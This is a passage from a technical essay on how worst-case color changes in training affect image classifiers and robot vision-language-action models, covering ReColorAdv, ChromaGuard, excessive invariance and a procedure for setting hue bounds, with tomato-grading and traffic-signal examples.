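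The allowed color changes are small. In the RGB version, each channel can change by about 25 levels out of 255, which is enough to turn the ripe tomato orange, moving its hue from 7.5° to about 26°, but not green. The main version uses CIELUV, a color space in which distances roughly match the differences people see, and limits the change along each of its three axes to 6% of the scale.

They started from a trained ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10 and trained it for 50 more passes through the data, with half of each batch consisting of unaltered images. In effect, the loss was:

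½ × (loss on the original image) + ½ × (loss on the worst recoloring found)

The unaltered half of the training images should protect accuracy on clean images, so training on recolored images alone might have lowered it more. Laidlaw and Feizi also trained networks that converted every image to gray before classifying it, so the search for worst-case color changes could affect these networks only by changing brightness.

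| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|
| Color, ordinary training | 92.2% | 3.0% |
| Color, trained against ReColorAdv | 88.7% | 45.8% |
| Gray, ordinary training | 88.3% | 4.1% |
| Gray, trained against ReColorAdv | 85.8% | 38.9% |

Training against ReColorAdv lowered the color network's clean accuracy by 3.5 points. Removing color from the images reduced accuracy by 3.9 points and gave almost no protection, because small changes in brightness were enough to defeat the gray network. Laidlaw and Feizi conclude that converting images to gray is not a workable defense.

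The gray networks also help separate the loss of color information from the training's other effects. A gray network has no color information to lose, yet its clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Subtracting this from the color network's 3.5-point loss leaves about 1 point that might come from weaker use of color. The trained color network was still 2.9 points more accurate than the trained gray one, so it kept most of the benefit of color. The 1-point estimate is rough, because the results have no error margins and the search for worst-case changes differed between the two networks. It also applies to a narrow bound and to classes such as trucks and ships, which rarely differ in color alone.

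A small drop in clean accuracy can mean that the training had little effect. Another network, trained against ReColorAdv and pixel noise together, kept 88.5% clean accuracy but scored only 19.5% under ReColorAdv and 5.2% under both together.

The score also depends on the number of search steps. The network trained on color changes scored 50.2% with 100 steps, the number used in training, and 45.8% with 300.

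### Does training against pixel noise increase reliance on color?

Kihara and colleagues suggested that training against pixel noise may make a network rely more on color by suppressing fine texture. This training does not deliberately recolor images, and noise of up to 8 levels per channel can hardly change the color of a tomato. If the tomato's RGB value is (200, 60, 40), the noise can raise its hue from 7.5° to at most 13.5°.

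In the gray-image test, the network trained with adversarial noise lost 25% of its accuracy and the ordinary network lost 16%. But the adversarial network also trained for 50 passes through the data instead of 120, and without RandAugment, a standard set of random alterations that includes changes of saturation and contrast. Its greater sensitivity to color could come partly from training without those alterations.

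A network trained on random noise, which kept RandAugment, makes this second explanation more plausible. Kihara and colleagues found that it resisted fine-grained noise much better than the ordinary network did, and its average accuracy over rotated hues was 0.8 points higher. So resistance to noise doesn't always make a network more sensitive to hue.

Hsiung and colleagues provide a broader comparison because they tested pixel-noise networks that other groups had trained. The table gives the share of correct answers that the hue search overturned, shown as a range where several pixel-noise networks shared a design.

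| Dataset and design | Ordinary | Pixel-noise training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.3% | 39.9–49.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 14.4% | 19.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 19.7% | 21.5–23.0% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34 | 2.4% | 4.0% |

When hue changed, all seven pixel-noise networks lost a larger share of their correct answers than the ordinary network of the same design. But they were also more sensitive to changes unrelated to hue. On ImageNet, the share of correct answers overturned by rotation rose from 12.2% to at least 19.9%, and the share overturned by brightness changes rose from 9.5% to at least 14.6%. Both increases were proportionally larger than the smallest increase for hue. The pixel-noise networks may be less certain of their answers in general, so the hue results alone don't show that they rely especially on color.

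Pixel-noise training helps with small color changes. Laidlaw and Feizi's pixel-noise network scored 50.6% under ReColorAdv, compared with 45.8% for the network trained against ReColorAdv itself, although its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.8%. A slight recoloring resembles pixel noise that is the same everywhere, while a half turn of the color wheel is far outside the changes used in training. Engineers who expect large hue shifts therefore shouldn't rely on pixel-noise training, and those whose classes differ in color should check whether it has made the network more dependent on color.

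### A robot choosing between a red ball and a blue one

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet can't show how much accuracy a model can lose by ignoring color, because shape and texture identify most of their classes. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) tested vision-language-action models on a task that depends on color alone. These networks receive camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. The model must decide which of two balls to pick up, which is a choice between two classes even though the model is not a classifier.

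The researchers wanted these models to withstand colored light. In a simulator, a program ran 300 trials to find the spotlight color, intensity, height and beam angle that disrupted the robot most. The model SmolVLA completed between 58.4% and 89.4% of tasks in normal light, depending on the task set, and none under the worst spotlight.

They then trained SmolVLA on randomly altered images. Hue could shift by up to 180° in either direction, and the program multiplied saturation by 0 to 4 and brightness by 0.2 to 3. Contrast and sharpness changed less. Under the worst spotlight, the new model completed between 47.2% and 93.2% of tasks, almost the same as in normal light.

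The model had apparently learned from the altered images to ignore color. Watanabe and colleagues found this by giving both models gray camera images in the simulator. The main tests included 500 attempts at each task set.

| Task set | Ordinary, color images | Ordinary, gray images | Full-range changes, color images | Full-range changes, gray images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% | 0.0% | 79.4% | 80.1% |
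| Object | 89.4% | 10.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

The model trained with full-range color changes worked about as well without color as with it. This was hard to see from its scores on color images, because the simulated tasks rarely require a robot to tell objects of the same shape apart by color. It did clearly worse than the ordinary model only on LIBERO-10, by about 8 points.

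Watanabe and colleagues next used a real robot arm with two cameras. In the one-ball task, the arm had to put a red ball into a black bin. In the two-ball task, it had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed, and the balls differed only in color. The models learned from demonstrations in which a person controlled the arm, 50 for the one-ball task and 240 for the two-ball task. The researchers ran 40 trials of the one-ball task and 80 of the two-ball task, 40 for each instruction.

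They compared ordinary training, training with the full-range color changes, and their own method, ChromaGuard. ChromaGuard uses the same ranges for saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but leaves hue unchanged, so comparing it with full-range training isolates the effect of changing hue. The table gives SmolVLA's success rates in percent. Each margin is the larger side of the 95% confidence interval.

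| Training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Two balls, normal light | Two balls, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.5 ± 15.5 | 0.0 + 8.8 | 78.8 ± 10.2 | 21.3 ± 10.2 |
| Full-range changes | 77.5 ± 15.0 | 67.5 ± 15.5 | 48.8 ± 10.8 | 37.5 ± 11.0 |
| ChromaGuard | 85.0 ± 14.1 | 67.5 ± 15.5 | 95.0 ± 7.2 | 88.8 ± 8.8 |

With one ball, both kinds of altered training protected the robot equally well from the spotlight. With two balls in normal light, training on the full-range changes lowered success from 78.8% to 48.8%, while ChromaGuard raised it to 95.0%.

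In normal light, the ordinary model failed in 17 of 80 trials and grasped the wrong ball in 2 of those. The model trained with full-range color changes failed in 41 trials and grasped the wrong ball in 37 of those (90.2%). It succeeded 39 times and chose the wrong color 37 times, about what random choice would produce. This matches the limit for invariant classifiers, since a 120° hue shift turns the blue ball red while the instruction stays "blue".

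The 30-point drop understates the loss of color information, because failures of other kinds fell from 15 to 4. The altered images had therefore made the robot better at grasping but unable to choose between the balls. ChromaGuard also had 4 failures in normal light, none involving the wrong ball.

The difference is too large to be due to chance in the trials. The 95% intervals run from about 69% to 86% for ordinary training, 38% to 60% for full-range changes and 88% to 98% for ChromaGuard. These intervals don't account for variation from retraining the models.

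Under the spotlight, ChromaGuard succeeded in 88.8% of the two-ball trials and chose the wrong ball only twice. It did so without training on hue changes, even though a colored lamp can change the hues a camera records. The cameras' automatic white balance may have corrected some of the tint.

ChromaGuard's protection came largely from varying brightness widely. Watanabe and colleagues tested each variant in 40 two-ball trials. Success under the spotlight was 60.0% when they left brightness unaltered as well as hue, and 45.0% when they narrowed the ranges for brightness and saturation. Leaving saturation unaltered made almost no difference, with a success rate of 87.5%. None of the variants grasped the wrong ball in normal light.

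A harder test used red and pink balls, which have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness. One might expect ChromaGuard to fail here, because its training varies both widely. The table gives success rates over 40 trials, with the share of failures that involved the wrong ball in parentheses.

| Training | Normal light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.0% (92.9%) | 20.0% (37.5%) |
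| Full-range changes | 50.0% (75.0%) | 37.5% (76.0%) |
| ChromaGuard | 82.5% (42.9%) | 72.5% (100%) |

ChromaGuard still did best, possibly because both balls were in view. Multiplying the whole image's saturation by one factor usually leaves the pink ball paler than the red one, so the robot can compare them. Under the spotlight, though, all 11 of ChromaGuard's failures were wrong-color grasps, which suggests that the remaining color signal was fragile.

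The second model, π0.5, showed a much weaker pattern. With two balls in normal light, its success rates were 47.5% with ordinary training, 40.0% with full-range changes and 51.3% with ChromaGuard, and the intervals overlap. Wrong-color grasps made up 35 of the ordinary version's 42 failures. It chose the right ball hardly more often than the wrong one, so it had almost no color accuracy to lose. Watanabe and colleagues suspect the model's earlier training is the cause. Under the spotlight, the full-range version reached 47.5% and ChromaGuard 55.0%, both well above the ordinary version's 18.8%.

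The study describes ChromaGuard as adversarial training, with a formula that takes a maximum over the permitted changes. Finding that maximum would take too much computation for models of this size, so the researchers drew random values from wide ranges instead. The result therefore measures the effect of an extreme form of color jitter. A true worst-case search over the full color wheel could pick the shifts that swap red and blue, so it would probably harm the robot's choice at least as much. Nobody tested this, however, and the random version had already reduced the choice to chance.

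### The experiment that is still missing

None of these experiments isolates how much worst-case color training reduces accuracy on classes that differ in color. Hsiung and colleagues searched for the worst hue but combined it with other changes. Laidlaw and Feizi trained on color changes alone, within a narrow bound and on classes that rarely depend on color. Watanabe and colleagues chose a task that depends entirely on color but did not search for the worst change.

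More recent robustness tests don't measure the effect of training on worst-case color changes either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for example, includes hue shifts over the whole color wheel and multiplies saturation by 0.1 to 1.9, but it draws these values at random instead of choosing the worst ones.

A direct test could use photographs of ripe and unripe fruit, or of bird species that differ mainly in plumage color. Researchers would train the same network three ways, without pixel noise or rotation: on unaltered images, on images with random color changes, and on images with the worst-case color changes within the same bound. Repeating this for several bounds would show whether clean accuracy falls slowly at first and then sharply, as expected from the two-score tomato example. Researchers would also need to report accuracy for each class separately.

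## How wide can a color bound be before the true class changes?

A color bound is too wide if it permits a color change that would make a competent person assign a different class. For a photograph of a ripe tomato, the limit is the smallest hue shift that makes people call the fruit unripe. This limit varies between images and depends on human judgment, so engineers have to estimate it from measured colors and the labels people assign.

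### Two opposite failures

Tramèr and colleagues describe two ways a classifier can fail on an altered image. Let O(x) be the class people assign to image x, and let f(x) be the classifier's answer, which we assume is correct for the original. Let x* be an altered copy within distance ε of x.

The classifier is oversensitive if f(x*) differs from f(x) even though the true class is unchanged. It is excessively invariant if f(x*) equals f(x) even though the true class has changed, so that O(x*) differs from O(x). The usual definition of an adversarial example covers only alterations that change the classifier's output, and it assumes that every alteration within ε preserves the true class, which is false when the bound is too wide.

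People may also find that an altered image belongs to none of the classes. A blue tomato, for instance, is neither ripe nor unripe. Tramèr and colleagues reserve a "garbage" answer for such images and leave them out when they define the smallest class-changing perturbation:

ε*(x) = the smallest size of a change Δ for which O(x + Δ) is a different valid class

Hue changes are measured in degrees. Suppose people call a close crop of tomato skin ripe at hues below 50° and unripe above that. The ripe crop at 7.5° then has an ε* of 42.5°. A more orange but still ripe crop at 40° has an ε* of only 10°.

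Color jitter with a hue setting of 0.1 shifts hue by up to 36°. This can't push the first crop past 50°, but it can turn the second a yellowish green at 76°, which would still be labeled "ripe", incorrectly.

A classifier that outputs "ripe" for every input is never oversensitive, but it is excessively invariant because its output stays the same even when the true class changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use this extreme case in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* to argue that sensitivity, invariance and accuracy need separate checks.

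They also show that one defect can cause both failures. In their example, points lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same center and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier uses a point's distance from the center to decide which sphere it is on, but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. An adversary can move a point along the outer sphere so that more of its length lies in the ignored coordinates. The classifier then measures a shorter distance and wrongly switches to "inner". The adversary can also push a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by adding length only in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier still answers "inner". A test that checks only for changed answers would find the defect on the outer sphere but miss it on the inner one.

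### Why a single distance can't separate the classes

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Ordinary distances between images are far from meeting this condition. In one of their examples, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changed the pixels by the same total amount as imperceptible random noise.

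Hue distance can be misaligned with the true classes even when hue separates them perfectly. If humans place the boundary between ripe and unripe at 50°, a ripe crop at 40° is 40° away from a ripe crop at 0° but only 20° away from an unripe crop at 60°. Suppose we train a network to give one answer for all hues within some distance of the crop at 40°. If the distance is below 10°, the training preserves the true class but doesn't cover the shift to 0°, so the network may still fail there. If the distance is above 10°, a network that meets the requirement must call some unripe fruit ripe.

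The second failure is certain, but the first is only possible, because a network with a narrow bound may well have learned from other red tomatoes to classify the crop at 0° correctly. Training within one fixed distance therefore can't rule out both failures, though a classifier that labeled every image as people do would avoid both.

For the crop at 40°, a bound that allows 40° toward red and 9° toward green would solve the problem. But photographs vary in many more ways than hue, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given such a distance, we could keep one labeled photograph of each class and assign every new photograph the class of the nearest one, which alignment guarantees is the right class. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives us an aligned distance, since we can set the distance to 0 for two images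 of the same class and to 1 for any other pair.

Engineers can avoid teaching a model wrong labels by choosing a color bound smaller than ε* for nearly every image. The bound doesn't have to match ε* exactly, but a smaller one will leave out some harmless color changes.

### The certified network that people disagreed with

Tramèr and colleagues tested how far this problem affects real networks by changing pixel brightness in MNIST's handwritten digits. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), each pixel could change by up to 0.3 in one test and 0.4 in another. Their program took a test digit and searched the training set for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and resizing to improve the match. It then changed the brightness of each pixel in the first image toward that of the matching pixel in the second, as far as the bound permitted.

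Forty people labeled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the labelers agreed on a new digit. They made 100 images automatically for each bound, and one researcher also altered 50 images by hand.

| Largest change per pixel | Automated images that changed class | Hand-made images that changed class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
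| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At the wider bound, the program found far fewer class changes than a person using an image editor did. An automated search can therefore make a bound look much safer than it is.

The researchers also tested a network whose designers had proved that it was at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated images, it gave the original digit's label 96 times, but its labels matched people's on only 63 images. Because it departed from the original label only four times, at least 59 of those 63 matches were on images that people also gave the original label. On the hand-made images, its labels matched people's just 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it assumed that the true label stayed fixed.

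Ordinary networks also had trouble with these unusual images, so robust training doesn't explain all of the disagreement with people. Among images that changed class within the 0.3 bound, an ordinary network matched people's labels on 33%, and a network adversarially trained with that bound matched them on none. Within the 0.4 bound, the ordinary network matched them on 51%, while Binary-ABS, a network with a conventional robust accuracy of 60% at that bound, matched them on 8%. These percentages are based on a few dozen images at most, but every robust network did worse than the ordinary one.

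Agreement with people also fell as the training bound grew. A network trained with a bound of 0.2 already showed more excessive invariance than the ordinary network on images altered by 0.3 or more. Robustness, however, fell sharply beyond the training bound. A network trained with a bound of 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4. If hue behaves similarly, a bound just below ε* could still make a network invariant to changes just above ε*, which is a reason to set the bound further below it.

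### Why the test set may not reveal the problem

An overly robust network can still be highly accurate on ordinary test images if the data contain another clue to the class. Tramèr and colleagues construct a task in which one feature, equal to +½ or −½, defines the true class. A second feature, equal to +1 or −1, nearly always agrees with the first in the collected data. A network that uses only the second feature gives the same answer under any change of up to 0.99 in each feature. But a change of just over ½ in the first feature changes the true class without changing this network's answer.

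Something similar could happen if workers photographed most ripe tomatoes in dark crates and most unripe ones in white crates. A network trained against hue shifts of 60° could learn to classify the tomatoes by crate. It would have high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on test photographs from the same workers, but it would label an unripe tomato in a dark crate as ripe.

Varying the accidental clue makes this solution harder to learn. For the digits, Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training images and added worst-case noise. As the noise bound grew, it became harder to train networks to fit both kinds of change, and the trained networks' labels matched people's more often than those of networks trained on noise alone. They still did worse than an ordinary network. The equivalent for the tomatoes would be to photograph both kinds of fruit in both kinds of crate before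 training on any color changes.

### Which color changes should count as attacks?

Whether a changed answer is an error depends on the definition of adversarial risk, the share of images on which an adversary can make the classifier fail. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that researchers have not universally agreed on a definition. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) compares three definitions, which differ in what the new answer is checked against. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues give a fourth in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), which excludes perturbations that change the image's label.

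The table shows how all four apply to a ripe tomato that a classifier labels correctly. A hue shift then turns the tomato green enough for people to call it unripe.

| Definition | Compare the new answer with | If the classifier still answers "ripe" | If it switches to "unripe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | its old answer | no failure | failure |
| Corrupted instance | the original image's true class | no failure | failure |
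| Error region | the altered image's true class | failure | no failure |
| Suggala and colleagues | the class people assign, if it has not changed | not counted | not counted |

Under the first two definitions, a classifier scores better if it ignores the change of class. The corrupted-instance definition still suits a photograph of ripe fruit taken under a greenish lamp, because the packer wants to know whether the fruit itself is ripe. The error-region definition suits a recoloring that represents a different fruit. If no permitted change alters the true class, all three definitions agree for any image that the classifier initially labels correctly.

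Suggala and colleagues define an attack with the help of a reference classifier g, such as human vision. A change δ counts as adversarial only if:

f(x) = g(x), g(x + δ) = g(x), and f(x + δ) ≠ g(x)

The classifier must be right at first, then change its answer while people keep theirs. Suggala and colleagues then consider training that minimizes ordinary error plus λ times this adversarial risk, where λ sets the weight on robustness. They prove that if g is the most accurate classifier possible, every solution also has the highest possible clean accuracy, whatever the value of λ.

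This doesn't contradict the loss of clean accuracy in the earlier two-score tomato example, where the adversary could move color evidence across the class boundary. Suggala's definition excludes such changes. Whether it should exclude them depends on their cause. If a greenish lamp caused the change, leaving the photograph out of the score doesn't help the packer.

Conventional adversarial risk does include label-changing perturbations. Suggala and colleagues also prove that, even with this kind of risk, there is no trade-off if almost no image lies within ε of a point where the most accurate classifier's prediction changes. For tomato crops with a boundary at 50°, a bound of 20° meets this condition if no crop has a hue between 30° and 70°. Keeping the bound below ε* for nearly all images therefore has much the same effect as excluding label changes one by one.

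Excluding class-changing colors one by one is hard in training, because the program would need a human answer for every color it tries. It could use an approximate rule g in place of people, but Suggala and colleagues note that if g is not the best possible classifier, training has to compromise between accuracy and agreement with g. A large λ makes the network more likely to copy the rule's mistakes. Theoretical work also still uses the older convention. For example, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) adds a penalty of 1 whenever an adversary can move a point into the opposite class.

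### Setting the bound step by step

These arguments suggest a procedure for setting a hue bound. The tomato measurements below are invented to show the arithmetic.

1. Photograph examples of every class under the same neutral light and measure their hues. Suppose ripe fruit runs from −5° to 20° and unripe fruit from 80° to 115°.

2. Find the two classes that come closest and measure the gap between the nearest edges of their ranges. Here it is 80° − 20° = 60°. The class averages, 7.5° and 97.5°, are 90° apart, so using the averages would overstate the room available.

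3. Set the bound below half the gap, and subtract the color variation that the training photographs already contain. Half of 60° is 30°. If lamps and cameras have already shifted some photographs by 10°, the training may add less than 20°. A ripe tomato at 20° could then reach just under 50°, and an unripe one at 80° could come down to just above 50°.

4. Ask people to label images at both ends of the bound. They should not see the original photograph, and they need a "can't tell" option.

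5. Train networks with several bounds up to this limit, and plot clean and robust accuracy for the classes that depend on color.

The human labels in the fourth step matter because people may not put the boundary in the middle of the gap. If they called tomatoes unripe from 40°, the image at 49° would have the wrong label, even though no unripe fruit in the collection could reach the same hue within the bound. The bound therefore has to respect both half the gap, which keeps images of two classes from becoming identical, and ε*, where people change their answer. With the human boundary at 40°, the bound in this example would have to fall from 20° to 10°.

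Disagreement about an image's class is also a sign that a bound may be too wide. In another of Tramèr's digit tests, the program could change a few pixels by any amount. Most labelers agreed on a new digit for 55 of 100 images and on the original digit for 34, but they did not agree on the other 11. An engineer who counted only clear changes of class as unsafe would accept those 11 images.

The check becomes more reliable as people label more images. If none of 300 randomly chosen edge images changes class, the true share of label changes is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A check of 30 images could easily find no changes even if the true share were 5%. Each class needs its own sample, because a color bound that is safe for cars may still change the class of tomatoes.

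If training also changes saturation and brightness, labelers should see the extremes in combination, because a red object may keep its class after a small hue shift or a small loss of saturation but lose it after both. Two extremes each for hue, saturation and brightness make eight versions of every photograph.

In the final step, clean accuracy alone gives little warning, because most of the accuracy loss can come late, as it did in the two-score example. Robust accuracy can also be high for the wrong reason, as with the crates. It would help to add a third curve showing how often each network agrees with people on images just outside the bound whose class has changed. If that curve falls as the bound grows, the networks are becoming too invariant, even if clean accuracy has not changed.

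### Traffic signals: classes with gaps between them

Traffic signals should be an easy case because regulations fix their colors. Standards describe a color by its chromaticity, a pair of numbers that represents hue and saturation but not brightness. Each signal color has a permitted region, and the regions for red, yellow and green road signals don't touch, so a lamp halfway between red and yellow should never be on sale.

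The Institute of Transportation Engineers' purchase specification, listed on its *LED Traffic Signals* page, sets minimum performance requirements for American LED signals in service. EN 12368 applies to European signal heads, and DIN's *Traffic control equipment* (2024) describes the current German version as covering the visual performance of red, yellow and green lights.

Regulators can base such regions on the same kind of human test that a color bound needs. For the US Federal Aviation Administration study *Nonincandescent Source Aviation Signal Light Colors*, Bullough, Skinner and colleagues (2012) asked people with normal and deficient color vision to identify white, yellow, red, blue and green lights. They used the answers to recommend regions where people are likely to identify a color correctly and unlikely to confuse it with another. For white lights, they also compared judgments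 with and without a background light that accustomed the eyes to a warmer white. For images, this suggests controlling the screen and room lighting when people label the edge of a bound.

The edge of a regulated color region may not be where people start to see a different class. Bullough and colleagues report that the aviation rules for white were nearly 50 years old and based on incandescent lamps. The rules excluded some bluish LEDs that people may well see as white. A small shift out of a permitted region can break the rule without changing the class, so the region gives a cautious estimate of ε*.

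A standard also does not guarantee the color of every lamp on the street. In a study for the state of Illinois, *Evaluation of LED Vehicular and Pedestrian Modules*, Hajbabaie, Benekohal and colleagues (2009) checked signals from four manufacturers against the ITE specification. Laboratories had certified some modules that did not meet every requirement. The laboratory had tested one company's round yellow and green signals only for electrical noise, so there was no evidence about their color. Round signals from three of the four companies complied, some with reservations.

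Cameras add variation in color, so the hue gap between two classes in photographs can differ from the gap in the standard. In the 2024 study of urban robots, the recorded hues of red and green pedestrian lights were at least 140° apart, so a bound under half that gap can be almost 70°. The limit for human viewers is probably lower, because a red pedestrian light shifted by 60° looks yellow, and people may not call it either red or green.

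For vehicle signals, yellow allows a much smaller bound. The red and yellow hue ranges in the AnchorReasoning color rule overlap, so a bound based on them would be zero. But these ranges are program settings, not measurements of typical lamps. An engineer would have to measure red and yellow lights with the cameras in use, and might find that a task with only "stop" and "go" allows much larger shifts than one with all three colors.

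People's answers may also depend on how much of the signal an image shows. If a hue shift turns the top light of a full signal green, the light has the color for "go" in the position for "stop", and a labeler might well choose "can't tell". Given a tight crop of the same light, the labeler would answer "green". Images with and without a visible housing therefore need separate checks.

### Tomato grades: classes without gaps

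The earlier examples had a gap between ripe and unripe tomatoes because they left out the stages in between. Official grading covers the whole range. The US Department of Agriculture's *United States Standards for Fresh Tomatoes* (1973), published online in the eCFR, divides red-fleshed tomatoes into six color classes.

| Class | Share of the surface that has changed color |
|---|---|
| Green | none |
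| Breakers | up to 10% tannish-yellow, pink or red |
| Turning | more than 10% and up to 30% tannish-yellow, pink or red |
| Pink | more than 30% and up to 60% pink or red |
| Light red | more than 60% pinkish-red or red, and no more than 90% red |
| Red | more than 90% red |

Neighboring classes share a boundary, so half the gap between them is zero. For example, a tomato with 31% of its surface pink is one percentage point from the boundary with Turning. Any bound that permits a noticeable color change could therefore move some tomatoes into a different class.

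In a simple model, the safe hue shifts are small. Suppose the hues on a partly ripe tomato are spread evenly over 90°, from red to green, and every hue below 40° counts as pink or red. Each degree of hue shift then moves about 1.1% of the surface across that line. The Pink class spans 30 percentage points, or 27° of shift, so a tomato in the middle of the class has an ε* of 13.5°. A tomato in the middle of Turning has an ε* of 9°. The tomato with 31% pink skin changes class after a shift of about 1°.

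Color jitter with a hue setting of 0.1 can move 40% of this surface across the line. A tomato that is 45% pink would then appear either 5% or 85% pink, which changes its class from Pink to Breakers or Light red. The same setting kept typical crops of fully ripe tomatoes on the correct side of a 50° boundary, so a bound that works for two coarse classes can be too wide for six finer ones.

The labels near a boundary are uncertain even without recoloring. Licensed inspectors apply the rules using instructions such as USDA's *Shipping Point and Market Inspection Instructions for Tomatoes* (2005), and a chart of 12 color photographs illustrates the classes. Some tomatoes don't fit the definitions neatly. For example, a tomato that is 25% pink and 20% tannish-yellow has changed color over too much of its surface to be Turning, but it has too little pink to be Pink. The rules also allow up to 10%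 of the tomatoes in a lot to differ from the stated color.

The correct class can also depend on which standard the buyer uses. USDA's *United States Consumer Standards for Fresh Tomatoes* (1948) also has Turning and Pink classes. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the rules, Turning includes fruit with up to half of its surface pink, and Pink covers one-half to three-fourths. A tomato with 40% of its surface pink is therefore Pink under the first standard and Turning under the second.

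One way to handle the uncertainty is to train on soft labels, which give each class a probability. If 60% of inspectors call a tomato Pink and 40% call it Turning, the label becomes (0.6, 0.4). The usual loss is then:

L = −0.6 × ln(q for Pink) − 0.4 × ln(q for Turning)

Here q is the probability the network assigns to a class. The loss is 0.67 if the network outputs (0.6, 0.4) and 1.85 if it outputs (0.99, 0.01), so training discourages false confidence. But soft labels, like hard ones, go out of date after recoloring. If a color shift reduces the pink area from 31% to 20%, the label should put almost all its probability on Turning.

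An engineer could train the network to estimate the colored share instead of a fixed class. The program can remeasure the share after each recoloring and update the target. The same network then works for both standards, since only the cutoffs differ. This approach depends on a reliable rule for which hues count as pink or red, and it assumes that the recoloring represents a change in ripeness rather than lighting.

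Scoring can also account for the order of the classes. Calling a Pink tomato Turning is a one-step mistake, while calling a Red one Green is a five-step mistake. Suppose the buyer accepts one-step mistakes. The tomato with 31% pink skin then has an effective margin of 21 percentage points, because it would have to fall to the Breakers class before its old label was two steps off. In the simple model, this margin is about 19° instead of 1°. The gain is smaller for a tomato just inside Turning, which has to lose only about 10 points, or 9°, before it counts as fully green.

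A third option is for the classifier to abstain and pass uncertain fruit to a person. If the colored shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the classifier abstained within 3 points of the cutoffs at 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, it would pass on 24% of the tomatoes. Robustness tests have to count abstentions, because otherwise a classifier could get perfect robust accuracy by abstaining whenever the color shifted.

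### One bound for everything, or several?

A global bound applies the same limits to every image. It is simple, but the two closest classes determine how wide it can safely be. In a collection of tomatoes and cars, a hue limit of 20° would keep the tomato labels correct but exclude most car paint colors, while widening it to 180° to include those colors would make the tomato labels wrong.

A per-class bound gives each class its own width. Training can always use one because every training image has a label. The difficulty seems to come later, when a classifier has to work on photographs whose class nobody knows. But a fixed classifier doesn't need to know the width in advance, as long as the widened classes stay apart. For classes a and b, the condition is:

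bound for a + bound for b < gap between a and b

With equal bounds, this is the half-gap rule. In the five-step example, the measured gap was 60°. If we ignore variation from lighting, ripe fruit could have a bound of 15° and unripe fruit a bound of 40°. Ripe fruit would then reach hues up to 35°, and unripe fruit would come down to 40°. A classifier with its boundary at 37° would label both correctly without information about which bound applies. If the bounds were 30° and 40°, a photograph at 45° could come from either class, so no classifier could label it reliably.

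Some methods need a width when they make a prediction, such as those that average the answers for several recolored copies of the new photograph. Using the width of the predicted class is circular, because a wrong first answer selects the wrong width, which may then lead to the same wrong answer. Using one global width avoids this problem.

Per-class bounds can also create a new shortcut in training. Suppose only the unripe tomatoes receive large hue shifts. Photographs with bluish or yellowish leaves will then almost always be labeled "unripe", so the network can learn to use leaf color to predict the label. It may then label a ripe tomato under an unusual lamp as unripe. Class-specific settings also backfired in one of Kirichenko and colleagues' cropping experiments, so any per-class bound needs testing on all classes, including those whose settings have not changed.

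A per-image bound follows ε*(x) more closely. With a human boundary at 50°, a tomato at 0° could shift by almost 50° toward green, and one at 40° by less than 10°. For close crops, an engineer can set such a bound by limiting the final hue instead of the size of the shift, for example by never letting images labeled "ripe" go beyond 45°. This approximates the condition that Suggala and colleagues impose, with a hue rule in place of human judgment.

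The hue rule works only where it already identifies the class fairly well. For birds or skin, a program would need a more complex test of whether the class has changed. Tramèr's result on aligned distances implies that a perfect test would amount to solving the original task. A cautious rule that rejects too many recolorings is easier to build and does less harm than one that accepts too many.

Training could also learn the width from the data. If a program simply chose the width w that gave the lowest training loss, it would usually choose a width near zero, because unaltered photographs are easiest to fit. It therefore needs a reward for wider bounds:

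minimize [ average loss with width w − λ × w ]

Here λ sets the size of the reward. Suppose widening the bound w is harmless up to 30° and then adds k × (w − 30)² to the loss. The minimum lies at w = 30 + λ/(2k), so the learned bound exceeds the harmless range. With k = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the bound is 35°. A smaller λ reduces the excess, but the loss alone isn't enough to determine how small λ should be.

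A learned width also reflects only conflicts in the training data. If the collection has no tomatoes with hues between 20° and 80°, labeling a recolored fruit at 50° "ripe" causes no conflict, even if people would call it unripe. In wide shots, the network can recognize the recoloring from the blue leaves, so the loss may stay low for even larger shifts. A learned width can be a starting point for the third step of the procedure, but people still have to label the images at its edge.

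## Can changes of lighting be separated from changes of object color?

Software can separate changes of lighting from changes of object color fairly well when a photograph shows more than the object and the light is daylight or an ordinary bulb. It often fails on close crops and under colored lamps. This suggests that an engineer can limit the color changes used in training to those that a different light could produce, instead of using a hue bound, which limits the size of a change whatever its cause.

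The greenish lamp moved the ripe tomato's hue from 7.5° to 50°, although the tomato was still ripe. A hue bound narrow enough to protect the ripeness labels would exclude that lamp, while a bound on the causes of color change could include it.

### One light, three gains

A pixel's value depends on the light E, the reflectance S and the camera's sensitivity R at every wavelength. Suppose that each of the camera's sensors responded to only one wavelength, λc for channel c. The integral would then shrink to a single product:

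P(c) = E(λc) × S(λc) × R(c)

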